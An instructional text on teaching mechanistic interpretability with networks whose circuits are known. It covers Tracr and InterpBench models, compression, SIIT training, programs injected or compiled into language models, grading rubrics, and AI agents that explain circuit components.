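Using a key with one circuit assumes that there is only one circuit to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers. On average, they found 535.8 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. This is possible because XOR can be built in several ways, for example as "either but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

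In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit that chooses the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, yet each chose the right name every time with everything else set to zero. The researchers object that scoring against a Tracr or InterpBench circuit assumes only one mechanism is correct.

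Their result does not show that GPT-2 normally runs two complete, separate mechanisms. Removing only the first circuit's edges reduced accuracy to 46 per cent, even though almost all of the second circuit remained. Either the 96 edges the two circuits share matter a great deal, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off. A circuit that is sufficient on its own may therefore not describe what the whole network does.

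*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports a milder conclusion. Its 75 circuits all came from a task in which the model copies an earlier token, and they differed mainly in how common the tokens were. The circuits had different edges, but circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared across most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same kind of tokens also gave different edges, so much of the variation came from the search.

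In defence of compiled models, one can reply that their construction determines which circuit is correct. The repeated-letter network has 4,096 possible sets of edges. Under interchange, 256 of them are perfectly faithful, but all 256 contain the same four true edges, and any other edges are unnecessary. There is only one smallest faithful circuit, because Tracr built a single route for each variable and no component reads the decoys.

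The smallest circuit can easily stop being unique. Suppose the instructor replaces head C with a second copy of head A and changes the MLP layer so that it works if either copy supplies the previous letter. There are then two smallest circuits that work with everything else set to zero, one through each copy. A student who found the second copy would lose marks under a key that listed only head A. The full network uses both, so the best answer names both heads and explains that either is enough. Decoys should therefore never duplicate a step that the program needs.

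### When two explanations are the same

Two students can also describe the same circuit in different words, or give different algorithms that produce the same answers. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. For example, a student might explain `frac_prevs` as "count the x's, then divide by the position". This gives the right answers, but a network that fits it has to hold the count somewhere, and `frac_prevs` never does. The explanation is therefore not equivalent to averaging the indicator, so the instructor can mark it wrong.

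The same work tests equivalence without needing to know either algorithm. It makes variants of two networks by changing components outside their circuits, then checks whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the networks share an algorithm, the network's own variant should be closer only about half the time. The score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

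where n is the number of rounds, each with one comparison per network, and s is the number of comparisons in which the network's own variant was closer. If this happens half the time, s equals n and the score is 1. If it happens every time, s is 2n and the score is 0.

The test case was deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. Six RASP programs solved it, four by sorting the list and two by counting, and each program had 100 trained variants. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting and counting programs. The method can therefore detect broad differences in approach, but it compares whole networks and needs many variants, so it is impractical for marking one student's work. The definition also depends on the level of detail. A student who draws a head and an MLP layer as one box may be right at that level but still miss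 what the exercise asked for.

### Handling a circuit that differs from the key

Some disagreements disappear once the student states how they got the circuit. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report which graph they used, how they chose its parts, how they broke ties, what a random baseline would score and at what level they compared circuits. Breaking ties at random, for example, cut the overlap between their two networks' most important heads from 0.666 to 0.028. In another comparison, two extractions from the same network overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but the random baseline for one of the networks was already 0.75 to 0.77. Students can put these five details at the top of their submission.

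If the circuit still differs from the key, the instructor can test it in four steps:

1. Check that the student used the components and the replacement that the assignment specified.
2. Keep exactly the submitted edges, replace the rest and compare the answers with the full network's.
3. Ask the student to predict the output after specific replacements, including replacements of components that are in the key but not in the submission. Gupta and colleagues treat faithfulness as a weaker form of this test.
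4. Repeat the second and third steps on new kinds of input, such as different lengths or rarer letters.

The student in the worked example would fail the second step. They would also fail the third if asked to replace head B, because they would expect the output to change and it wouldn't. But a student who found the duplicate of head A could pass all four steps by explaining that either copy is enough, and the instructor should then correct the key.

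## Building more realistic models with known circuits

The answer key for a Tracr network can be strict because the compiler gives each variable its own dimensions and a single route to the output. Ordinary training does not produce networks this tidy, and students may come to rely on the tidiness without noticing. Researchers have tried to make networks with known circuits less artificial by compressing the residual stream, training a new network to follow the circuit, running several circuits through one layer, and planting a circuit in a language model. Each method changes the network after the answer key is written, so the key may no longer be correct.

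### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues compress a Tracr network with a single matrix, W, which has a row for each of the D original dimensions and a column for each of the d new ones, with d smaller than D. If vectors are written as rows, a component that wrote h to the residual stream now writes hW, and one that read h now reads hWWᵀ. Each row of W is the vector that represents one original dimension in the compressed space. If a row is all zeros, the network has dropped that dimension. Dimensions whose rows aren't at right angles interfere with each other, as in superposition.

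They freeze all the other weights and train W to minimise the average, over inputs, of

L_out + Σᵢ |hᵢ − ĥᵢ|²

L_out measures how far the compressed network's answer is from the original's. In the second term, hᵢ is the output of layer i in the original network and ĥᵢ is that layer's output in the compressed one. A run takes one to four hours on two CPU cores, so an instructor doesn't need special hardware.

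Compressing the letter-counting network `frac_prevs` from 14 dimensions to 6 left its performance essentially unchanged, but compressing it further made it worse. Lindner and colleagues examined W in a version with 8 dimensions. The variables the task needs, `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, mostly had separate directions. The dimensions for "a", "b" and "c" were gone, because the network only has to know whether a letter is an x. The position dimensions overlapped, which does little harm because only one is active at a time. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, did not separate the useful variables from the useless ones in this way.

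The directions for `is_x` and `tokens:x` also overlapped, and Lindner and colleagues suggest this is because they carry similar information. Such an overlap can change the circuit. Suppose that when the second head reads `is_x`, it receives 0.8 of what the first MLP layer wrote plus 0.2 of `tokens:x`, which comes straight from the input. On an ordinary run the two always agree, so the answer is right and the training loss is zero. If the network is then run on "xacx" with the first MLP layer's activation taken from "accx", the uncompressed network returns 0, 0, 0, 1/4. In the compressed network, the second head receives 0.2, 0, 0, 1 and returns 0.2, 0.1, 0.07, 0.3. The answer key already included the edge from the input to the second head, but only for carrying positions. In the compressed network the edge also carries letters, so a student who reports this is right.

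Such a change occurred in the sorting network `sort_unique`, which switched from encoding the target position as a one-hot vector to encoding it as a single number. The average cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The key's list of components may well still be correct, since the first MLP layer can still send a target position to the second head, but its description of what that layer sends is not. Lindner and colleagues concede that the compiler's labels are then no longer an exact ground truth.

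An instructor who compresses a network should therefore compare the layers' outputs with the original's and repeat every replacement the key depends on. Components that were completely zero also stay zero after compression, as Gupta and colleagues point out, so students can still rule them out at a glance.

### Training a network to follow the circuit

The compression loss compares the two networks only on ordinary runs, which is why it can't detect the leak in the example. Interchange intervention training (IIT), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues published in 2022, also compares them while activations are being replaced. It starts from a new network with random weights and a map that assigns each variable of the program to one or more of the new network's components. If H is the Tracr network and N is the new one, the loss is

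L_IIT = Σ Loss( H(b, with V taken from s), N(b, with C taken from s) )

where b is the base input, s is the source, V is a variable in the program, and C is the part of N assigned to it. The new network must learn to respond to each replacement as the Tracr network does.

A network can have zero IIT loss and still do some of its computation outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network that should compute 3x + 2 in one of its three components. Suppose the three outputs are 3x, x + 1 and 1 − x, and the network adds them up. The total is always 3x + 2. With 1 as the base input and 4 as the source, replacing the first component's output gives 12 + 2 + 0 = 14, which is 3 × 4 + 2, as the program requires. The IIT loss is therefore zero. But replacing the second component's output gives 3 + 5 + 0 = 8, when the answer should have stayed at 5. The second and third components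 both depend on the input, and replacing only one of them stops their effects from canceling.

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a loss for components that the map leaves out:

L_strict = Σ Loss( y_b, N(b, with U taken from s) )

Here U is a component outside the circuit and y_b is the correct answer for b. Replacing U must make no difference. A third loss compares the network's ordinary answers with the correct ones. In Gupta and colleagues' original algorithm, training goes round this loop:

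1. Take a base input and a source input.
2. Choose a variable in the program at random, make the same interchange in both networks, and adjust the new network's weights to bring its output closer to the Tracr network's.
3. Choose a component outside the circuit, replace its activation, and adjust the weights so that the output stays at the correct answer for the base.
4. Run the network on the base with nothing replaced, and adjust the weights towards the correct answer.

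Training stops when the network passes every test of the first two kinds on a separate set of inputs.

In the 3x + 2 example, strict training could produce three components that output 3x, 1 and 1. The two components outside the circuit then have constant outputs, so interchanging their values between inputs doesn't change the answer. But they still contribute to it, and setting one of them to zero gives 3x + 1.

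The answer key is also less detailed than Tracr's. Training determines which component carries each variable but doesn't constrain how the component encodes it. It also doesn't constrain whether a head does its part of the computation through where it attends, what it copies, or both. The key therefore shouldn't be more detailed than whole heads and MLP layers.

### What InterpBench contains

Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to build InterpBench, a set of 86 networks. Of these, 85 follow Tracr circuits, and the last follows a simplified version of the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. Their main evaluation covers 16 of the Tracr-based networks and the sentence-completion one. They added the other 69 later, 59 of them from TracrBench programs. Each of the first 17 networks usually took between one and eight hours to train on a single graphics card. On some tasks, runs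 with different random starts gave very different results, so an instructor training a new network may need several attempts.

For most classes, a ready-made network is enough. InterpBench includes at least five of the six exercises in the earlier easy-to-hard list: odd or even word lengths, `frac_prevs`, `pair_balance`, the histogram and reversal. The networks load directly into TransformerLens, and each comes with a file listing the edges of its circuit. In the sentence-completion network, each step of the circuit occupies an entire layer, so teachers can ask students to name the layer but not the head.

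In networks trained with IIT alone, several components outside the circuit had large node effects. With SIIT, which adds the strictness loss, the largest effect of any outside component in the evaluated networks was 9 per cent, on `frac_prevs`, and most were zero. The components inside the circuit usually had effects close to 100 per cent, with some exceptions. On a task that copies the input, one component of the planted circuit had an effect of zero, so a student who left it out would be right even though the file lists it as part of the circuit.

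Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who built on this work in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024), warn more bluntly that some tasks in the first release do not work as intended and others are pure memorisation. They name five tasks as the most robust. The table combines their choice with Gupta and colleagues' measurements. The middle columns show the largest effect of any single component outside the circuit, and the last shows the network's accuracy when all outside components are replaced with their averages at once.

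| Task | Interchange | Zeros | Accuracy with averages outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running fraction of x's (`frac_prevs`) | 9% | 43% | 0% |
| Opening minus closing brackets (`pair_balance`) | 0% | 100% | 53% |
| Label each token rare, common or frequent | 1% | 11% | 95% |
| Remove consecutive duplicates | 0% | 7% | 83% |
| Keep only the first copy of each token | 4% | 11% | 89% |

The first two rows are alarming because an instructor who tested the planted `frac_prevs` circuit by replacing the outputs of all other components with their averages would give no marks to a student who had found it exactly. Gupta and colleagues note that these two networks output numbers, which count as wrong if they are off by 0.05 or more, and that replacing many components at once can push any network into an abnormal state. But even with a tolerance of 0.1, the `frac_prevs` network was right only 29 per cent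 of the time, so its errors were not just slight misses.

Training may be partly responsible, because it replaced outside components one at a time. If eight of them each shifted the output by 0.03, none would count as having an effect, but together they could shift it by 0.24. Constant contributions like those in the 3x + 2 example would explain much of the damage from replacing components with zeros, but not the damage from replacing them with averages. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the outside components with large effects under zero ablation had small activations that varied little, but they could not account for all of these components.

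For a class, labelling tokens by frequency is a safer task than `frac_prevs`, even though `frac_prevs` is the simpler program. Instructors who want the running fraction can try a later InterpBench version with longer inputs. Its training replaced several components outside the circuit at the same time, but the model still needs the same check before anyone relies on it.

### How realistic these networks are

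Gupta and colleagues made histograms of the weights in three kinds of `frac_prevs` network and used KL divergence to measure how far each histogram was from that of an ordinary trained network. The Tracr network scored 6.87, the SIIT network 0.16 and the IIT network 0.12, where 0 means identical. This shows that SIIT removes Tracr's most obvious peculiarity, its large number of zero weights, but it is a weak test of anything else, because shuffling the entries of a weight matrix would destroy the computation without changing the histogram.

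The other evidence is behavioural. The researchers ran ACDC on each kind of network at a range of thresholds, replaced everything it rejected with average activations, and recorded the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the results for SIIT networks correlated with those for ordinary networks at 0.80, compared with 0.57 for Tracr networks and 0.86 for IIT networks. The gap between SIIT and IIT is too small to mean much, but it would make sense if forbidding leaks made a network a little less natural. On most tasks, circuits were also harder to recover with ACDC in SIIT networks than in Tracr networks, so students will probably find them harder too.

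Researchers can use the sentence-completion task to compare a planted circuit directly with one that formed during ordinary training. In the InterpBench network, components in the planted circuit had effects of between 48 and 100 per cent, and those outside it had at most 0.1 per cent. In GPT-2 Small, components in the published circuit had an average effect of 2.8 per cent, against 0.9 per cent for the rest, and some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. The first MLP layer, which the researchers who found the circuit did not study, had an effect of 99.9 per cent. A student who has seen only the planted circuit will expect a much sharper boundary between the circuit and the rest of the network than GPT-2 Small has.

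InterpBench networks are also unrealistic because each implements only one small algorithm, which has too few variables to need superposition. Gupta and colleagues therefore did not use the benchmark to test sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating overlapping variables. Students can learn to find circuits in these networks, but they won't encounter neurons that take part in several unrelated tasks.

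### Ranking the search methods

Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC with subnetwork probing and other search methods. The table compares ACDC with each of the four other methods by area under the ROC curve on the 16 main networks. The effect size is the probability that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen network is higher than the other method's score on another randomly chosen network, so 0.5 means no difference.

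| ACDC compared with | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.910 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing on components | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.541 | 0.028 |

ACDC clearly beat the first two. Its lead over subnetwork probing on edges was tiny, and the p-value of 0.028 is weaker evidence than it looks. Comparing five methods takes ten pairwise tests, and one or two of these can easily fall below 0.05 by luck or because of small, consistent differences that don't matter in practice. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC because the difference between them is not significant. With only 16 networks, it is safer to say that they could not distinguish the two.

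EAP's poor result may have more to do with the networks than with the method. EAP relies on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in SIIT networks were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks made no mistakes. A class exercise that compares the two methods on an InterpBench network therefore favours ACDC. But on the odd-or-even task, a natural first exercise, every method except EAP beat ACDC, and Gupta and colleagues did not find out why.

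### Several circuits in one layer

Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to remove the one-job limitation by building networks with known circuits and *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. They wanted the polysemanticity to arise from training, so instead of forcing it by assigning variables from different tasks to the same neuron, they only required several circuits to pass through the same MLP layer.

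They used four tasks. The first is to determine whether the brackets in the string so far are balanced, and the second is to determine whether there are more opening than closing brackets. The third is to blank out any letter that repeats the one before it, so "aabcca" becomes "a_bc_a". The fourth is to blank out every letter that has appeared anywhere earlier, which gives "a_bc__". They wrote each circuit by hand and first trained it into its own network to make sure a transformer could carry it out.

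Several tasks were combined in one model by starting each input with a token that identifies its task. Each circuit kept its own attention heads, a spare head read the task token, and all circuits shared the MLP layers. The model was then trained with SIIT, using a program that runs every task and returns the answer for the one the token identifies.

Interchange interventions can give such a network tokens that don't belong to the task it is performing. In the letter task, token number 4 might be "c", while the bracket task has no token 4. If a replacement switches the task from letters to brackets, the program has to process "c" as if it were a bracket. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced such tokens with random ones from the right alphabet. They also had to choose the bracket strings carefully, because random strings are almost never balanced and a network can score about 99 per cent by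 always answering "no".

They made two changes to SIIT. The original algorithm adjusts the weights three times for each batch of inputs, once for each loss, so in effect it searches for three different solutions in turn. They replaced this with a single adjustment for the combined loss, which had worked badly with standard settings, and lowered the optimiser's β₂ setting from 0.999 to 0.9. The lower β₂ made the single adjustment work by shortening the optimiser's memory of past gradients from roughly a thousand steps to ten.

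The other change prevents backup behaviour. If training replaces only one outside component at a time, two of them could both copy the circuit's work, and a later layer could ignore whichever one's output differed. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave every outside component a 50 per cent chance of being replaced on each step, so that training replaces both members of such a pair a quarter of the time and the backup fails. This was a precaution, as they had not observed a network behaving this way. Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for the 69 later InterpBench networks. These are not quite perfect. In the histogram network, for instance, replacements outside the circuit changed the answer 0.4 per cent of the time.

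Anders and Garriga-Alonso published the combined networks, but they ran out of time before testing whether any neuron had become polysemantic. Tasks that share a layer don't necessarily share neurons. An MLP layer usually has several times as many hidden units as the residual stream has dimensions, so four small tasks could each use a separate group of units. The training losses apply to the layer as a whole, so they don't favor shared neurons over separate ones.

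A class could investigate this by replacing one hidden unit at a time, using sources from the same task as the base, and recording which tasks the model gets worse at. A unit that affects both bracket counting and letter repetition is a good candidate for a polysemantic neuron, but one that affects only a single task is not, even if it is active during the others. Students cannot check their answers against the planted circuit, because it specifies only which layer performs the computation, not what the neurons inside it do. Tests of sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Anders and Garriga-Alonso ask whether an autoencoder that fails to find the expected variables is at fault, or whether the training did not do what it was supposed to.

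### Injecting a program into GPT-2

A network that does four toy tasks is still much simpler than a language model. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) trained the language model GPT-2 Large to carry out a compiled program while keeping its other abilities. They injected three programs, each into a separate copy of the model: counting the x's in a string, adding two numbers, and checking that each type of bracket balances. Different types of bracket may cross, so "[(])" is correct.

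The training loss has three equally weighted parts. One rewards correct answers on the task. Another keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text close to those of the original GPT-2. The third ties the model to the program:

L_alg = (1/k) Σᵢ (1 − cos(Phᵢ, cᵢ))

Here hᵢ is GPT-2's residual stream after layer i, cᵢ is the Tracr network's stream after the same layer, and k is the number of layers in the Tracr network. P is a matrix, learned at the same time, that maps GPT-2's dimensions to Tracr's. The loss is lowest when every variable in the program can be read from GPT-2's stream at the right layer.

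P may be able to read a variable that the model doesn't use, so after layer k, Vergara-Browne and Soto split the stream into the part that P reads and the part that it doesn't, and replaced the second part with that of another input in the same batch. For example, if the stream were (3, 5) and P read only the first number, training would keep the 3 and replace the 5 with another input's second number. To answer correctly, the model has to get its information from the part that P reads. This swap is a form of interchange intervention, applied to everything outside the program's variables.

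All three injections worked on familiar inputs. The model reached 99.9 per cent accuracy on brackets, 99.2 on counting and 95.0 on addition, where the original GPT-2 had scored almost zero, and its predictions on a Shakespeare text hardly changed. The variables were also readable. For "[(])", P correctly recovered the number of unclosed square brackets after each character (1, 1, 0, 0) and the number of unclosed round ones (0, 1, 1, 0).

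Unfamiliar inputs are the better test of whether the model is running the program. The table compares its percentage accuracy with that of a GPT-2 trained the same way but without the program.

| Task | Change to the inputs | Can the compiled program do it? | Injected | Without program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Last bracket missing | Yes | 96.6 | 75.3 |
| Brackets | A new type of bracket | No | 99.1 | 84.3 |
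| Counting | Every y becomes a z | Yes | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Counting | Nothing but x's | Yes | 21.9 | 33.3 |
| Addition | A carry runs through every digit | Yes | 47.8 | 49.1 |
| Addition | Four-digit numbers | No | 0.9 | 6.6 |

The counting program looks only for x's, so changing the y's to z's can't affect its output. But this change cut the injected model's accuracy from 99.2 to 4.6 per cent, so the model was not running that program. The bracket model did much better, and the injection clearly helped, but its success with a new type of bracket is hard to attribute to the program, which has no rule for that type.

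Vergara-Browne and Soto also tested whether the bracket model uses the injected variables by adding noise to the stream after layer k. Noise in the directions that hold the answer did more damage than the same amount in random directions. This is good evidence that the model uses the final result, but they did not replace the intermediate counts one by one, so it does not show that the model computes the result from those counts, as the program does.

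We therefore know which variables should be readable after each layer, but not which of GPT-2's heads and MLP layers compute them, and even this partial answer can't be relied on outside the training inputs. This rules out an exercise in which students find the circuit and check it against a list of correct components. Students could instead train their own linear readouts for a variable such as the number of unclosed brackets, compare them with P, and then replace the variable's value to see whether the model's answer changes accordingly. The counting model would make a good second half of the exercise, since students could see a convincing explanation fail when the y's are replaced with z's. Each injection took about ten hours on one graphics card, and the code is public.

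### Compiling exact circuits into a language model

Injection blends the program into the model's own activity and loses some of the program. In November 2026, two projects instead kept the planted part exact by keeping it separate.

Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, added arithmetic circuits to two current open models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without any training. A compiler computes the new weights, as Tracr does. The circuits add, subtract and multiply whole numbers of up to six digits, except products too large for the layout.

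The main obstacle was normalisation, which Tracr leaves out. In these models the scaling factor can vary more than 250-fold, so a 7 in the stream might reach the next layer as 0.14. Sah solves this by storing a reference value of 1 next to each number. If normalisation turns 7 and 1 into 0.14 and 0.02, their ratio is still 7. The MLP layers can't divide directly, but they can add up many copies of a simple curve at different scales, and the sum approximates an integral whose value is the ratio.

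Sah put the circuit in new dimensions, adding 1,140 to Granite's existing 2,560. Clearing space among the existing dimensions instead gave nearly the same accuracy on arithmetic but ruined the model's language. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose from 14 to 1,743, whereas it stayed at 14 with the added dimensions.

With the compiled circuit, the first whole number Granite wrote was correct on 97 per cent of 1,200 problems, up from 16 per cent without it. For Qwen, the figure rose from 47 to 99.5 per cent. In both models, fine-tuning on 12,800 examples did much worse than the circuit. In more than 11,000 pieces of text that contained no suitable problem, the circuit never activated.

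The answer key for such a circuit is as reliable as Tracr's, since the weights come from a known construction, and Sah confirmed that removing individual mechanisms damages the arithmetic. But the circuit is as artificial as Tracr's, and anyone who compares the widened model with the published one can see which dimensions are new. Rotating the residual stream would hide a circuit's dimensions in a Tracr network, but when Sah rotated the widened model's stream, arithmetic accuracy dropped to zero and the model could no longer produce normal language. The model's normalisation multiplies each dimension by its own factor, so a rotation changes the model's computation unless those factors are first moved into the matrices that follow.

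Searching for the circuit would therefore be a poor exercise, but the model contains both a learned and a compiled way of doing arithmetic, which no small network offers. Qwen could already solve nearly half the problems before the circuit was added, and only the compiled method is known. The compiled circuit ignores some formats, such as "888+-25=" without spaces, and leaves those problems to the learned method. An advanced class could compare what happens inside the model on problems the circuit handles and problems it ignores. The class would need a graphics card with about 8 to 11 gigabytes of memory to run the compact version.

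In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) compiled a small neural network that writes children's stories one character at a time. They trained it using only whole-number weights and on/off neurons, so that a compiler could reproduce its calculations exactly, and placed the compiled network in 40 new layers before the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. When the user asks for a story, the new layers write it and suppress the output of Qwen's own layers. In the runs Chawla and Dhiman checked, the output matched that of the original story network character for character.

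The instructor would know every operation in this model but have no explanation to grade students' answers against, because most of the planted circuit is itself a trained network, with 5.7 million non-zero weights that nobody has interpreted. The exception is the circuit's memory, which Chawla and Dhiman designed by hand. It has eight tables that record which character last followed a given run of 2 to 12 characters, and students could reasonably be asked to find them. But the combined model takes up 18.1 gigabytes, and Chawla and Dhiman share the code only on request. A Tracr program that looks up what last followed the current letter would teach the same idea and run on a laptop.

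## Explaining what each component does, by students and by AI agents

A student who has found the circuit of `frac_prevs`, the network that computes the running fraction of x's, can name its one MLP layer and one attention head but still has to work out that the layer marks the x's and the head averages the marks. Khan and colleagues built AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark for this step, and HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), an AI agent that attempts it. The agent receives a circuit and five input-output examples, and has to explain what each component does and what the whole network computes.

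### Observe, guess, test

HyVE works on one component at a time, following a loop that students can copy. In their worked example, Khan and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 4.6 to run HyVE on the first MLP layer of InterpBench's `frac_prevs` network.

1. The agent recorded the layer's output for different letters. The outputs for "x" and for other letters were about 2.65 apart, while those for two letters other than "x" were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart.
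2. It proposed that the layer detects whether a letter is an x and writes the same signal wherever the x occurs.
3. It replaced the layer's output for an "x" with the one for a "c", and then did the reverse. The network's answer changed almost as much as if the letter itself had changed, with normalised effects of about 0.97 and 0.99.

The first step alone would not have been enough, because a decoy can also respond differently to x's without affecting the answer.

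If a test refutes the hypothesis, the agent proposes another, up to three per component. Under its instructions, an ambiguous result counts as a refutation, which is a good rule for students too.

### Five role tags and a three-point scale

The benchmark covers 84 circuits with 163 components, about two per circuit. Khan and colleagues left out the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John, because a language model might have memorized the published answer. They traced each remaining component back to its line of RASP, then gave it a one-sentence description and one of five tags. In the table, the `frac_prevs` examples are theirs, and the others apply their definitions to programs from earlier sections.

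| Tag | What the component does | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Detects a property and outputs yes or no | The MLP layer in `frac_prevs` that marks x's | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions as one quantity | The head in `frac_prevs` that averages the marks | 32 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | The head in reversal that fetches the mirror-image letter | 11 |
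| Mapper | Converts one value into another at each position | The MLP layer in the histogram that turns 1/(1 + count) into the count | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more variables | The MLP layer in `pair_balance` that subtracts one fraction from the other | 33 |

A component's type makes its tag easier to guess, because every head is an aggregator or a router and every MLP layer has one of the other three tags. Someone who called every head an aggregator and every MLP layer a mapper would get 104 of the 163 tags right, or 64 per cent, without running anything.

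The written descriptions are more informative. Khan and colleagues score them 0 for wrong, 1 for partly right and 2 for right. One agent wrote that the first MLP layer in `frac_prevs` detects whether each letter is an x and writes a yes-or-no signal, which scored 2. A description of the head scored 1. It correctly said that the head computes the running fraction from earlier positions, but added that the head attends more to x's, when it should attend equally to every letter so far. In a task about unique tokens, one head counts earlier copies of a token. The agent wrote that this head mostly preserves information at its own position, which scored 0.

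Two graduate students in computer science marked a sample of the answers independently, without knowing which model had written them. Khan and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means the two markers agreed perfectly, and 0 means they agreed no more than chance would predict. On the three-point scale, scores one point apart count as half as much disagreement as scores two points apart. κ was 0.83 for 68 component descriptions and 0.96 for 40 descriptions of the whole task, which were marked right or wrong. When the same two people judged whether a proposed experiment tested its hypothesis, κ was only 0.37.

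### Turning this into a rubric

A teacher could give up to five points per component:

| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | Wrong | Right | – |
| Description | Wrong role | Main role right, but a detail is missing or false | Right |
| Test | Doesn't test the claim | Tests part of the claim | Would rule out the closest alternative |

A student loses only one point for tagging the head in `frac_prevs` as a router if they also write that it averages the x marks over all letters so far. That seems fair, since the student understood what the head does and only mislabeled it.

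The markers agreed very little on the row for tests. Students can make it easier to grade by writing down the output they expect if their own explanation is right and the output they expect if a named rival explanation is right. If the two outputs are the same, the test can't distinguish between the explanations.

In InterpBench networks, a head's attention pattern may differ from the program's selector, so the teacher should also check any detail about attention before deducting a point for it.

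### How the agents did

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also scored all the descriptions, including their own, and the lower score counted. Neither consistently favoured its own descriptions. The scores for test design come from the human markers and cover only 17 components.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
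|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags right | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description score, as a share of the maximum | 46% | 58% | 59% | 25% |
| Whole task described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Test design, out of 2 | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Cost per circuit | $0.92 | $1.76 | $0.40 | own hardware |

The tag scores are modest, since guessing would get 64 per cent, and Qwen's is barely better than that. The descriptions of whole tasks are more impressive, although the five examples of inputs and outputs reveal a lot about the task.

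The three stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses about the 17 components on what they had observed. Most of their problems came when they tested those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests but often couldn't run them, because its code gave tensors the wrong shape, misused library functions or didn't account for the beginning-of-sequence token shifting every position by one. Claude's code almost always ran, but its tests were more often incomplete.

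One incomplete test concerned the head in `frac_prevs`. The agent planned to replace the head's output with its average and see whether the damage depended on the running fraction. This would show that the head matters, but not whether it attends equally to all letters or favours x's. A better test is to run the network on "xacx" while the head uses its attention pattern from "accx". If attention depends only on position, the output stays at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. If the head gave each x twice the weight of any other letter, its average at the fourth letter would fall from 2/3 to 3/5. (A later layer would normally have to correct the 2/3 to 1/2.)

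When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, scores for describing the whole task fell surprisingly little, from 75 to 65 per cent for Claude, from 83 to 69 for Gemini and from 63 to 60 for GPT-5.4. They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing a method. It described the whole task correctly as often as HyVE did with the same model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it only looked at activations, and in the other 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

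Haklay and colleagues found much the same on published circuits in ordinary language models. Their agent designed its own experiments and revised its hypotheses, making about 14 tool calls per component. Overall, it did no better than the same language model given a fixed set of results in a single request. A good final description is therefore poor evidence that the agent or student who wrote it tested anything.

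### A circuit in an ordinary language model

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on Llama-3-8B, using a circuit that adds three numbers. A group that included one of Khan's co-authors published the circuit after the agents' reported training cutoff, so the agents probably hadn't memorised it. Khan and colleagues selected ten components and ran their own interventions to establish what each one does.

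Three of the ten components are heads that each carry one number to the final position. Without the head for A, accuracy drops from 100 to 19 per cent. The head for C has two backups. Accuracy is 75 per cent without the main head, 41 per cent without the main head and first backup, and 12 per cent when all three are removed. Four other components appear to contain the answer when researchers translate their outputs directly into predicted words, a technique called the logit lens, but removing any one of them has almost no effect.

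Three people marked the descriptions, and the majority decided:

| | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, came last by a wide margin. It often treated signs of the answer in a component's output as proof that the network used them. This result comes from only one circuit, but students could easily make the same mistake.

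Claude's work on the second backup would make a good model answer. It first proposed that this head was the main carrier of C, removed it and saw no drop in accuracy. It then proposed that the head was a backup, removed it together with the other two heads for C, and saw accuracy fall further.

### What stronger models can do

The models in Khan and colleagues' study date from early 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. The code errors are probably the most outdated part of the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that agents completed all the engineering for two AI research projects without human help, though they made no substantial progress on the research questions.

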